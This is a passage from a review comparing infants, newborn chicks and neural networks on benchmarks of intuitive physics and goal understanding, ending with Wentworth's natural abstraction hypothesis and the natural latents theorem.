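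| Inaccessible goal | As in the multi-agent task | Barriers enclose the usual object and the agent goes to the other one | Both objects are within reach and the agent goes to the other one |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes the shortest route around a barrier | The barrier goes or moves, and the agent takes the new shortest route | The agent takes its old route, now a detour |
| Inefficient agent | The agent takes the same routes with no barrier in the way | The agent takes the shortest route | The agent takes a detour |
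| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key, removes a green barrier, and goes to the object behind it | The green barrier no longer blocks the object and the agent goes straight there | The agent fetches the key anyway |

The goal-directed task adapts Woodward's experiment on reaching, and the efficient-agent task adapts Gergely's animation of a circle jumping over a wall.

Machines also get a training set of 28,000 episodes, which contain only expected outcomes. In 10,000 of them, an agent finds its way to a single object. In another 10,000, an agent consistently chooses one of two objects right beside it. A new agent replaces the first one partway through each of 4,000 episodes, and in the remaining 4,000 an agent uses a key to escape from a green barrier.

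No training task matches a test task. To pass the goal-directed test, for example, a network has to combine what it learned about routes with what it learned about choices. Gandhi and colleagues describe the training set as a generous substitute for the infants' few minutes of familiarisation, and they allow developers to train a system on other material first. The comparison is uneven in both directions, because infants need only eight short videos but have already watched people for 11 months.

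### What the infants did

Stojnić and colleagues tested the infants at home over Zoom, while the parents kept their own eyes closed. An experimenter who didn't know which video was playing timed how long the infant looked, starting from the beginning of each video. The video froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on the screen for a minute or until the infant looked away for two seconds, whichever came first. The first experiment had 26 infants and two tasks, with 24 infants in each task. The second had 58 infants and all six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants in each, and followed a plan the researchers had registered beforehand.

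In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no real preference.

| Task | Longer looks at the unexpected outcome? | p, first experiment | p, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Yes | .040 | .049 |
| Efficient agent | Yes | .016 | .008 |
| Multi-agent | No, slightly longer at the expected outcome | – | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | No | – | .891 |
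| Inefficient agent | No reliable difference | – | .119 |
| Instrumental action | No | – | .853 |

The evidence is better for efficiency than for goals. With six tests, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will fall below .05 by luck. A common correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives .0083, and only the efficient-agent result would meet that standard. On the other hand, these were the two tasks that earlier research gave most reason to expect infants to pass, and infants passed both of them twice. (The paper's statistics for efficiency in the first experiment contain a slip. It gives an F value of 2.60, which doesn't fit a p of .016, though a t value of 2.60 would.)

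The other four results don't show that infants lack the abilities in question. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected outcome, so infants may have looked at it just because it was new. An earlier experiment, which did find that infants link goals to particular people, showed the new person in both outcomes. In the inaccessible-goal task, the barriers changed between familiarisation and test, and infants may have taken the new layout for a different place, where the agent's old habits might not apply. Infants had also never handled anything like the key and couldn't see how it removed a barrier. In earlier studies where infants understood a tool, they either knew how it worked, as with a cloth that brings a toy closer, or had a chance to use it first.

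### What the networks did

All three networks turned the eight familiarisation trials into a list of numbers summarising the agent, then used it to predict what would happen in the test. Two predicted the agent's next movement, a method called behavioural cloning. One of these processed the steps of each trial separately, and the other processed them in sequence. The third network predicted the next frame of the video. The surprise score was the largest prediction error at any moment of the test.

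All three networks had higher errors when an efficient agent took a detour, and the difference was larger than the infants'. None treated the agent's goal as an object. The separate-step network predicted that the agent would go to the old location, while the other two networks' errors were similar for both outcomes. On the full benchmark, the separate-step network got 26% of pairs right in the goal-directed task, well below chance, because the agent's object had always been in the same location during familiarisation. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer.

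Some apparent successes had simple explanations. The frame-predicting network had a lower error when the agent's usual object was out of reach and the agent went to a different one. A network could manage this by learning that agents go to objects and can't cross barriers, without knowing which object the agent preferred. In the instrumental task, the networks did best when the green barrier was missing. Always predicting a direct route to the object would be enough there, but would fail when the agent needed the key. Gandhi and colleagues found this pattern. The networks got about 99% of pairs right with no barrier, but only 47% to 63% when they had to tell a barrier that blocked the object from one that didn't.

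### Infant-like and correct are different targets

To compare the networks with infants overall, Stojnić and colleagues put looking times and surprise scores on a common, standardised scale within each task. They then took the average response to the unexpected outcome and calculated:

error = √(average over the six tasks of (infants' response − model's response)²)

The error was 0.297 for the frame-predicting network and 0.319 and 0.492 for the other two. A hypothetical model whose response was zero on every task would have had an error of 0.143, lower than all three.

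How badly the networks appear to do depends heavily on how small the infants' responses were. A model that never responds has an error equal to the typical size of the infants' responses. Because the infants' responses were small, any model with strong responses will have a large error, even if it is right. For example, a model that passed all six tasks with a standardised response of 0.5 on each would have an error of at least 0.5 − 0.143 = 0.357, which is worse than two of the networks that failed. Looking times also vary a great deal between infants, which shrinks their standardised responses, while a network's errors may be much more regular.

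A developer could aim for a system that is correct by the benchmark's labels or for one that is infant-like, but these aims conflict on most of the tasks. A correct system scores close to 100% on all six. If the infants' results are taken at face value, an infant-like system passes two tasks and shows no clear preference on the other four.

The machine version of the inefficient-agent task differs from the one in the table. Both outcomes show an agent taking a detour, and a system is scored as correct if its error is higher for an agent that used to be efficient than for one that never was. Gandhi and colleagues based this scoring on experiments in which infants had no expectations about inefficient agents, and they criticised the networks for expecting efficiency from both kinds. Stojnić and colleagues tested infants, found no reliable difference between responses to the two kinds of agent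 (p = .484), and concluded that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has been inefficient. If they are right, treating both agents alike is the infant-like response, but the benchmark scores it as wrong.

Their conclusion is rather generous to the infants, who did not look reliably longer when the inefficient agent took a detour. Failing to find a difference between two groups does not show that they respond alike. The data fit a default expectation of efficiency, but they also fit a weak expectation or one that only some infants have.

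### Inverse planning

In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) instead gave their system the relevant concepts from the start. Their method, inverse planning, assumes that agents plan their actions to reach goals efficiently. The system computes how an agent with a given goal would act, then uses probability theory to infer the agent's probable goal from what it did.

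The system tracks which object each agent prefers and how efficient the agent is. At first, it treats all objects as equally likely goals. With two objects, this is equivalent to starting the count with one imaginary choice of each. After eight trips to the same object, the probability that the agent will choose it again is therefore (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. For a new agent, the probability returns to 50%, as the multi-agent task requires. If barriers enclose the preferred object, the system rules it out, leaving the other object as the only possible goal.

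Efficiency is a number, β, that determines how strongly an agent favours cheap routes:

probability of action a = exp(βQ(a)) / sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions

Q(a) is minus the total distance the agent travels to reach the goal if it starts with action a. Each step counts as 1, or √2 if diagonal. The agent moves at random when β is zero and follows the shortest route more closely as β rises.

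Suppose an agent can only choose between a direct path and a detour that costs 2 more. The formula then gives the detour a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2β)):

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 73% | 98% |
| Detour | 27% | 2% |

The system doesn't know β in advance and has to infer it from familiarisation. Say that it considers only these two values and starts by treating them as equally likely. If the agent takes the direct path eight times, the odds in favour of β = 2 become (0.982 / 0.731)⁸, or about 10.6 to 1. Averaging over both values, the system then gives a detour in the test a probability of about 4%. If the agent takes the detour eight times instead, β is almost certainly 0.5 and another detour has a probability of 27%. The same movement is therefore much more surprising from the first agent than from the second. (The numbers are only for illustration, since Zhi-Xuan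 and colleagues used five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8.)

The system rates a test video on three measures: how much its estimate of the agent's goal changes during the video, how much its estimate of the agent's efficiency changes, and how improbable the movements are overall. It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so one very low value is enough to make the video implausible.

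The table gives pairwise accuracy on the full benchmark, where chance is 50%. The efficient-agent row covers tests in which the agent repeats its old route.

| Task | Inverse planning | Cloning, separate steps | Cloning, in sequence | Frame prediction | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | Passed |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | No clear preference |
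| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | No clear preference |
| Efficient agent | 94.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | Passed |
| Inefficient agent | 96.6 | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | No clear preference |
| Instrumental action | 98.5 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | No clear preference |

The system's answers match the labels almost perfectly, so they differ from the infants' responses on four of the six tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the system's inferences human-like, and the inferences probably do resemble what an adult would conclude after thinking about the videos. But the infant data don't support the idea that an 11-month-old watching these videos draws all of these conclusions.

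The researchers also built much into the system. It reads the position and identity of every shape from data files, so it never has to find an agent or an object in a picture. It has rules for how keys and barriers work. Its list of possible goals contains only objects, not locations, so it cannot make the separate-step network's mistake. The researchers tuned its plausibility ratings partly by hand and partly on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible behaviour, whereas the networks trained only on expected outcomes. Like ADEPT for physical objects, the system shows that a certain set of concepts is enough to pass the tests, but not how a learner might acquire them.

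### New situations in AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, including Spelke and Ullman, 2021), a second benchmark from that year, provides better evidence of what built-in concepts add. Its 8,400 videos are three-dimensional animations in which a sphere, cone or cube crosses ramps, walls, gaps and bridges. Two of its four scenarios resemble the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks. In the third, the agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to show whether there was an obstacle that explains the jump. In the fourth, the agent will cross a medium obstacle to reach one object but only a low one to reach another, and the observer has to infer which object it values more.

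The researchers compared two systems:

- An inverse planner, which rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator, guesses the agent's rewards and costs, simulates the path that such an agent would take, and measures how far the real path departs from it.
- A neural network, which summarises the agent's earlier behaviour and predicts its path directly.

Both received the true positions and sizes of everything in the scene, so the difference between them lies in the concepts rather than in perception. Shu and colleagues then varied what the systems had trained on:

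| Training | Inverse planner | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 96% | 90% |
| All but the kind of trial in the test | 94% | 65% |
| All but the scenario in the test | 94% | 71% |

A typical adult got 91%, and the average ratings of ten adults were right every time. With full training, the network looks almost as good as a person, but its score fell sharply when the test differed from the training. The inverse planner's score hardly changed.

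The network's individual scores partly explain this. On goal preferences, it scored 100% when the less preferred object was also harder to reach, but only 57% and 67% when both objects were equally hard to reach. It had learned that agents avoid difficult obstacles, but its predictions depended little on which object the agent had chosen before. In other trials, the agent either took a possible route or went straight through a wall. A network trained without such trials had not learned that walls are solid, so its knowledge of goals was of little use. It got only 5% of pairs right, meaning that in nearly all of them its error was lower for the agent that passed through the wall.

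Across trial types, the planner's accuracy also correlated more strongly with adults' accuracy (0.55) than the network's did (0.06). No infants took part, so AGENT can show whether a system agrees with adults but not whether it is infant-like.

### Later neural networks

Two later networks did better on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark without a built-in planner. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) describes a network trained only on the benchmark's training videos. It learned from pixels and used attention, which let it relate any moment of the familiarisation trials to the test. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced IRENE, which reads the scene from data files and represents it as a graph of shapes and the spatial relations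 between them. The scores below, like those of the original networks, use the largest error in each video.

| Task | Hein and Diepold | IRENE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient agent | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Inefficient agent | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental action | 84.7 | 71.5 |

Hein and Diepold's network was the first general-purpose network to pass the goal-directed task, so a network can learn from these videos that agents pursue objects. It apparently learned this as a fact about the scene more than about the agent, because it treated a new agent the same as the familiar one.

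The 34% score for the inefficient agent is wrong by the labels, but Hein and Diepold point out that it is closer to the infants' behaviour. They traced the network's activations and found that its early layers distinguished the two kinds of agent, but the difference almost disappeared in later layers, and the average errors were nearly equal. The error was slightly but consistently higher for inefficient agents, probably because the training set contained none, and this alone brought the score far below 50%. Pairwise accuracy counts a tiny difference as much as a large one, so it is a poor measure of whether a network treats two cases alike.

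They also found that a network could score high and still make wrong predictions. In the instrumental task, the network often predicted that the key and the barrier would vanish although the agent had not used the key. In 47% of cases it gave the key's position as a likely first step for the agent, even though the key was usually far away. In the training videos, the key had always been right beside the agent.

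IRENE's results have nearly the opposite pattern. It seems odd that a network could link preferences to particular agents while scoring at chance on preferences themselves. One explanation is that in the goal-directed task, the preferred object stays in about the same place during familiarisation, so a network that relies partly on place and partly on identity will get conflicting cues in the test. In the multi-agent task, the objects move around, and only identity is useful. But IRENE's errors might also reflect the arrival of a new agent in some way unrelated to preferences, and the scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

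Bortoletto and colleagues left the inverse planner out of their comparison because it makes strong assumptions and its developers tuned it on episodes similar to the tests. In their results, IRENE scored at chance on the goal-directed task, where the inverse planner scored 99.7%, even though both had direct access to the scene. Access alone therefore doesn't explain the planner's success, which probably comes mostly from its built-in assumption that goals are objects.

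### Judging intentions when two agents interact

Researchers have since applied inverse planning to scenes with two agents, which may help, ignore or obstruct each other. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 animations in which two shapes move around walls and push or pull objects towards coloured landmarks. They asked 200 adults to choose each agent's goal from a list of 36 and to say whether the agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average, the adults identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations.

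The researchers' model, SIMPLE, starts with several guesses about both agents' goals and strength, and about whether either wants to help or hinder the other. It simulates each guess, using a planner for the agents' decisions and a physics engine for their movements. The probability of a guess falls exponentially with the distance between the simulated and actual paths. SIMPLE then finds the stretch of video where a guess fits badly, revises the guess to suit that stretch, and repeats the process.

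Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with an inverse planner that had no physics engine, a neural network trained on their videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model. SIMPLE was the most accurate. Its probabilities for the various goals also matched the spread of people's answers more closely, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with less than 0.6 for each of the other systems.

The hardest scenes were those where both agents wanted the same object. When the agents pull it in different directions, all three shapes move together. The neural network tended to classify this as cooperation, and it got none of the relations right. SIMPLE detected that the jerky movement didn't fit a shared destination, but it identified only 59% of the goals, while people identified 76%. The planner without physics detected when two agents were ignoring each other, but it got only 35% of their goals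 right. Its poor score supports the view that people use what they know about objects to interpret agents, as did the failure with the wall in AGENT.

SIMPLE has an advantage over people and the other systems because its simulator appears to be the one that produced the animations. It needs many simulations for each video, and Ying and colleagues doubt that people make quick social judgements this way.

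Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results are hard to interpret. The prompt explained the shapes and the walls and asked for the ten most likely goals for each agent, with probabilities. A model that understands goals could still get a low score if it failed to follow the small shapes accurately, recognize pushing and blocking, or express its uncertainty in numbers. The researchers also used only one prompt and the default settings. The model dates from 2025, so its result is little guide to the best models of late 2026.

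The test also measures something different from the infant experiments. A model that correctly names the goal of an action it has just watched may have no expectation about what the agent will do when the objects swap places. Developers could check for this expectation by giving a multimodal language model the eight familiarisation videos and asking which of the two objects the agent will go to next. To compare the answer with infants' expectations, they would also have to leave out any hint that the shapes are agents with goals. The prompt for Gemini included such a hint, but the infants had to work this out for themselves.

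## Training models on the visual experience of children and animals

V-JEPA learned from videos of adults doing things such as cooking and playing sport, whereas an infant mostly sees the inside of a few rooms. When the two respond differently in a test, the cause could be how they learn or what they have seen. Researchers can reduce the difference in what they have seen by training a network on video from cameras worn on children's heads, as Garrido and colleagues suggested after their tests of V-JEPA. If the network acquires an expectation about objects, the child's view must contain enough information for at least one kind of learner to acquire it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the information could be missing or the network could be bad at using it.

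With animals, researchers can go further and control nearly everything the learner sees from birth.

### Head-camera video and IntPhys 2

The SAYCam collection has 472 hours of video from three children, who each wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on these recordings and compared it with three other networks on IntPhys 2, where chance performance is 50%.

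| Network | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed collection, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough to teach current networks intuitive physics. But a test on which every network scores close to chance can't show whether children's video is better or worse than other video. The V-JEPA trained on instructional videos had scored clearly above chance on the original IntPhys, so a score near 50% on the newer benchmark doesn't mean a network has learned nothing about objects. The SAYCam network may have learned as much as the V-JEPA, or much less. The networks also ranged in size from 215 to 654 million parameters, so even a clear difference in scores might have come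 from size rather than video.

The surprise scores were noisy. Su and colleagues plotted them frame by frame and found that the curves for a possible video and its impossible counterpart were very similar, even for a pair that all the V-JEPA networks got right. Small, irrelevant differences could therefore decide which video counted as more surprising.

SAYCam is also a small sample of childhood. Its 472 hours equal about seven weeks at ten waking hours a day, divided among three children. It records what the children saw but not what they did. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating their own movements to the changes they see, in which case video alone would leave out an important part of what they learn from. They point to BabyView, a newer collection that includes motion-sensor readings.

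### The Zero-shot World Model

Aw and colleagues used the video from BabyView but not the motion readings. Their version has 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. They call their network the Zero-shot World Model, where "zero-shot" means doing a task without training on examples of it. The network learns by filling in a video frame, given a tenth of that frame and all of an earlier one.

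The researchers made the split uneven so that the network has to infer motion. The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few visible patches of the second show where some of it has gone, so the network must predict how the rest of the scene moved. Very few patches are enough. In a check on 100 clips, revealing 1% of the second frame reduced the error on the remaining hidden patches by 65%. A network trained with 90% of both frames hidden was much worse at judging which of two points was farther away, scoring 72% instead of 94%.

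After training, the researchers query the network by making a small change to its input and looking at how its prediction changes. To find the outline of an object in a picture, they do the following:

1. They choose a patch on the object, such as the handle of a cup, and place it a little to one side in the second frame.
2. They also reveal the corners of the picture in their original positions, to signal that the camera has not moved.
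3. The network fills in everything else. If it has learned that a cup moves as a whole, it will draw the whole cup in the new position.
4. The researchers compare this prediction with the original picture and mark the pixels that moved.
5. They repeat the procedure in eight directions and combine the results.

They tested this on SpelkeBench, a set of 547 pictures in which people had marked distinct, bounded objects. The score is the area where the network's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the area that either covers. The Zero-shot World Model scored 0.50. V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video scored 0.37, and SAM2, which learned from large numbers of human-drawn outlines, scored 0.62. DINOv3, which learns from single images, scored 0.48 after training on BabyView when the researchers grouped patches with similar representations, and 0.52 with larger input pictures.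 A network can therefore learn where objects end from a child's video without predicting motion.

### A physics test with two frames

To test physical reasoning, Aw and colleagues made their own test from 100 pairs of pictures of a hand and one or two objects on a table. The network receives the first picture, a patch showing where the hand is in the second, and some patches from the border. It predicts the rest of the second picture. The prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second picture than to the first one, so predicting that nothing will change counts as wrong.

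Two sizes of the Zero-shot World Model trained on BabyView scored between 94% and 99%, depending on how the researchers measured closeness. Two sizes of the standard V-JEPA 2 scored 91% and 96%, but the V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView scored only 37%. Since that is below 50%, its predictions must usually have been closer to the first picture, as if nothing had moved.

V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce pixels, so the researchers compared its predictions using its own representations, and the scores of the two kinds of network aren't directly comparable. Comparing the two versions of V-JEPA 2 is more informative. The standard version did well, so the format of the test can't have been the main obstacle for the version trained on children's video. The choice of training video evidently made a large difference for this design, unlike in Su and colleagues' experiment. But the Zero-shot World Model learned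 from the same children's video, so the video contained enough information for a network that could use it.

The pass mark is lenient. The comparison covers the whole picture, including the hand, whose new position the network has been given. A network that moved only the hand and left the objects alone could still pass if the hand took up more of the picture than the objects did. Aw and colleagues therefore also measured the predicted movement of the objects themselves, counting an error of up to 50% as correct. These are the results for the larger Zero-shot World Model trained on BabyView, next to the core principle that each kind of scene most resembles:

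| Scene | Principle | Object the hand moves | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an object moves and the rest follows | Cohesion | 98% | 98% |
| A support goes away and the object on it falls | None | 84% | 81% |
| The lower of two stacked objects moves and carries the upper one | None | 83% | 83% |
| One object pushes another, which moves | Contact | 93% | 86% |
| One object moves and a separate one stays still | Contact | 99% | 99% |

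So the network did predict how objects move. The last kind of scene is a useful control because a network that had learned to move everything near a hand would also shift the second object. This network left it in place, with an average error of about one pixel.

None of the scenes tests object permanence. Aw and colleagues left it out because a network can fail such a test through poor memory, and they wanted to measure physical reasoning separately. V-JEPA's results on IntPhys 2 make that a reasonable worry. But the Zero-shot World Model receives only one earlier frame, so it couldn't keep track of an object that had been hidden for a while even if the test required it. Its high scores are good evidence that a network can learn something like cohesion and contact from children's video, but they aren't evidence about continuity or permanence, which much of the argument about infants has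 concerned.

The researchers also trained a network on 132 hours of video from a single child, aged 9 to 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks as the network trained on video from all 34 children, even when it was trained on the recordings only once and in roughly chronological order. The main training run used as many frames as a child sees in about 95 days, and the network made 80% of its eventual gain on the test of physical prediction within the first eight days' worth.

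This does not give a timetable for infants. BabyView starts at about five months and SAYCam at six, but looking-time experiments suggest that infants have some expectations about objects by two and a half to four months. The cameras therefore recorded children who could probably already tell one object from another, and whose interest in objects helped determine where the camera pointed. Neither collection shows what infants see before they acquire these expectations.

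### Chicks that have never seen anything hidden

Newborn chicks allow a cleaner experiment. They can walk on their first day, and they imprint on an object they see early in life, meaning they become attached to it and try to stay near it. If the object disappears, a chick will look for it, so researchers can give chicks a search task within days of hatching.

They can also raise the chick in a chamber where the only object is an image on a screen. *Computational origins of shape perception* describes chambers of this kind, which contain no solid objects. The food is grain, because grain doesn't hold a fixed, bounded shape.

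In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised them for four days with a single virtual object that never passed behind anything. In the tests, two virtual screens rose from the floor. Either the object moved behind one of the screens, or a screen moved in front of the object and carried it, hidden, to one side. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes.

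All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved. Their preference weakened in the second minute. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so each bird's results are fairly reliable despite the small sample.

A second experiment tried to teach chicks that object permanence is false. Four chicks grew up in a world where the object always came out from behind the screen it had gone behind. For four others, it always came out from behind the opposite screen, without crossing the space between the two screens. The second group saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones. When the object later went behind a screen and stayed there, all eight chicks searched behind that screen.

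Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and that contrary evidence doesn't easily change it. The first experiment shows that chicks can search for a hidden object in the right place without prior experience of hidden objects. But a chick that simply goes to where it last saw its companion would also pass most of these tests without representing the hidden object. The trials with the moving screen make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since the chick could follow whatever had covered the object. The same habit could also explain why contrary evidence had little effect in the impossible world, where chicks had to learn to walk away from the place they last saw the object.

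Visual experience still affects how chicks develop. Earlier studies found that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped instead of moving smoothly later had trouble with object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Whatever chicks have at hatching seems to need a certain kind of visual input to develop normally, even if that input never includes a hidden object.

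### Simulated chicks

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University Bloomington also trains neural networks in virtual copies of its rearing chambers. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares such networks with 35 chicks that had spent their first week with one object, seen from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, the chicks could recognise the object from 11 new ranges. The researchers trained the networks on images from a virtual camera moving around a copy of the chamber, then used probes to test whether the networks' representations separated the familiar object from a new one.

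Five learning methods gave scores between 68.5% and 82.6%, where chance was 50%. Part of this success came from the networks' convolutional design, which processes neighbouring parts of an image together and so builds in some spatial structure. Without training, a version with 10 layers scored 60% and one with 34 layers scored 76%. Training with the best learning method raised the 10-layer network's score to 89% but improved the 34-layer network's by only about four points.

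The group then tried transformers, a more general kind of network with no such spatial layout built in. These also learned the task, using only the fact that images close together in time tend to show the same thing. Most of them had difficulty with the same viewpoints as the chicks, which is better evidence of a similar process than a similar average score would be.

The probes had an advantage over the chicks because the probes trained on labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. A version without labels also worked for most of the networks that learned from images close together in time. But the study is only about recognising a visible object, which a system can do without expecting the object to persist when hidden.

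*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* compared real chicks with artificial ones that learned from experience in a virtual chamber. All the real chicks recognised an object against new backgrounds, but none of the artificial ones did, because they had learned to recognise the object together with its background. This is a failure of something close to cohesion, since an observer that treats an object as a separate, bounded thing should still recognise it when only the background changes.

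Wood makes a bolder case for the programme in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*. He argues that brains develop by reducing prediction error, much as a protein folds by reducing its energy, and that core mental skills can emerge this way without innate primitives. He cites simulations of object recognition, imprinting and the schooling of fish. These simulations support a narrower claim, that general-purpose networks can acquire some of the behaviour of young animals. The failed segmentation test suggests that such networks don't yet do this reliably even for visible objects. In a talk in March 2026, his colleague Samantha Wood (2026) gave the body a larger role, describing abilities that emerge when flexible networks are joined to suitably structured bodies. Evolution shapes those bodies, so this account still relies on a kind of inheritance.

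### What a machine's learning implies about innateness

Garrido and colleagues claim that core knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired. Their claim is relevant to infants only through one argument for innateness, which is that children's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to teach them about objects, so they must know about objects already.

The Zero-shot World Model weakens that argument as it applies to cohesion and contact, because its training video came from children. V-JEPA weakens the argument less as it applies to object permanence, because the model was trained on other video. None of the experiments described here shows a general-purpose network acquiring object permanence from a child's view of the world.

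Even if one did, infants might not learn it that way, since evolution could have given them the expectation even if they would otherwise have learned it within weeks. The chicks are the best evidence here that this happens in at least one species, because they searched correctly before they had seen anything hidden. But chicks hatch ready to walk and feed, while human newborns are far less mature, so the two species may get their expectations differently.

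Aw and colleagues describe their model as a form of "architectural nativism". On this view, a child is born with a network structure, a way of learning, and a few short programs for querying what the network has learned, but learns everything about objects from experience. They present their results as a challenge to strong nativism, which holds that the concepts themselves are innate. The comparison with V-JEPA 2 supports their claim that innate structure matters, because two models with different designs ended up with very different abilities after training on the same video.

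The line between machinery and content is less clear in the queries. The procedure for finding an object's outline treats whatever moves together as one object. The network learned which pixels move together, but the researchers supplied this rule, which is very close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. A nativist could reply that the model therefore has an innate concept of an object, located in the query. Aw and colleagues allow that evolution may have wired such queries into the brain, though they also suggest that children might learn them. The physics test is less open to the nativist's reply, because its query gives the network little more than the new position of the hand.

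Animals may also learn about objects before birth. During development, waves of spontaneous activity spread across the retina. Wood and colleagues point out that these waves are bounded, hold together and move along connected paths, rather like objects. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) describes training transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves. The early layers became sensitive to the orientation of edges, the later layers began to group objects by shape instead of colour, and each successive layer responded to a larger area of the image. Newborn animals' visual systems are organised similarly.

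The result shows that a structure can be present at birth without being specified directly in the genes. But it falls well short of object permanence, and the preference for shape may be partly due to the training images, which presumably had many moving edges but no variety of colours. The animal's own retina produces the waves, so they are not experience in the ordinary sense, and evolution could have shaped the waves as well as the system that learns from them.

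The dispute is partly about what "innate" means. Pandey and colleagues list Spelke among the theorists who think that genes encode the structure of the brain. But Spelke calls a system innate if it already works at an animal's first informative encounter with the things it applies to. By that definition, a chick's object permanence would be innate even if the chick had learned it from retinal waves before hatching.

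The disagreement seems more substantial for the chicks in the impossible world, where the object always reappeared behind the opposite screen. A network that learns by reducing its prediction error should come to expect this, if it can remember which screen the object went behind. The chicks saw thousands of examples and still searched behind the screen it had gone behind. Wood and colleagues suspect that an early critical period fixes the chicks' expectation before they see such evidence. Researchers could test this by training a network on simulated waves, slowing or stopping its learning at different points, and then raising it in the same impossible world. If only the networks that stopped learning early behaved like the chicks, a limit on learning would explain the chicks' behavior better than prediction alone.

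## Whether different learners converge on the same concepts

Learners with different designs that are exposed to the same world may come to divide it into the same basic kinds of thing, including objects that persist and agents that pursue goals. If so, the division would depend more on the world than on the learner. Two lines of research make versions of this claim, one starting from the structure of the physical world and the other from similarities between trained networks.

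### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
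- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict how the rest of the gearbox moves. Wentworth's examples are mostly physical, but a goal might work the same way. If you know that someone wants the toy bear, you can predict many different reaches.

A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". Rival scientific theories can all be useful, so a learner could have useful concepts that differ from ours. Wentworth replied to another commenter that people who have never encountered snow will lack the concept, but that those who have it won't have slightly different versions of it, because natural abstractions are discrete.

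Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one learner's concepts must translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither set of observations tells you anything more about the other.
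- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either set is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two distant parts of the gas, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent and Bob's variable meets the mediation condition, anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out Λ. This is because Bob's variable must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee.

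Suppose a coloured ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again. Let X₁ be the frames before it disappears and X₂ the frames after it returns. If the ball's colour is the only thing that links them, colour is a natural latent. But if X₂ is instead the frames in which the ball is hidden, colour fails the redundancy condition, because those frames don't show it. On this account, a learner needs to represent the hidden ball only if it has to predict the ball's return. V-JEPA trained on clips of about three seconds, so it rarely had to predict the return of anything hidden for longer, which may partly explain its short memory.

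The theorem gives only limited support for convergence. It assumes that the learners make the same predictions, but infants and V-JEPA differ in their predictions about solidity. It also allows Bob's variable to be the raw frames, a case that Wentworth and Lorell use in their proof. A learner that stored every pixel would therefore have all the information about the ball's colour without having any concept of a ball. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent.

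### Why alignment researchers care

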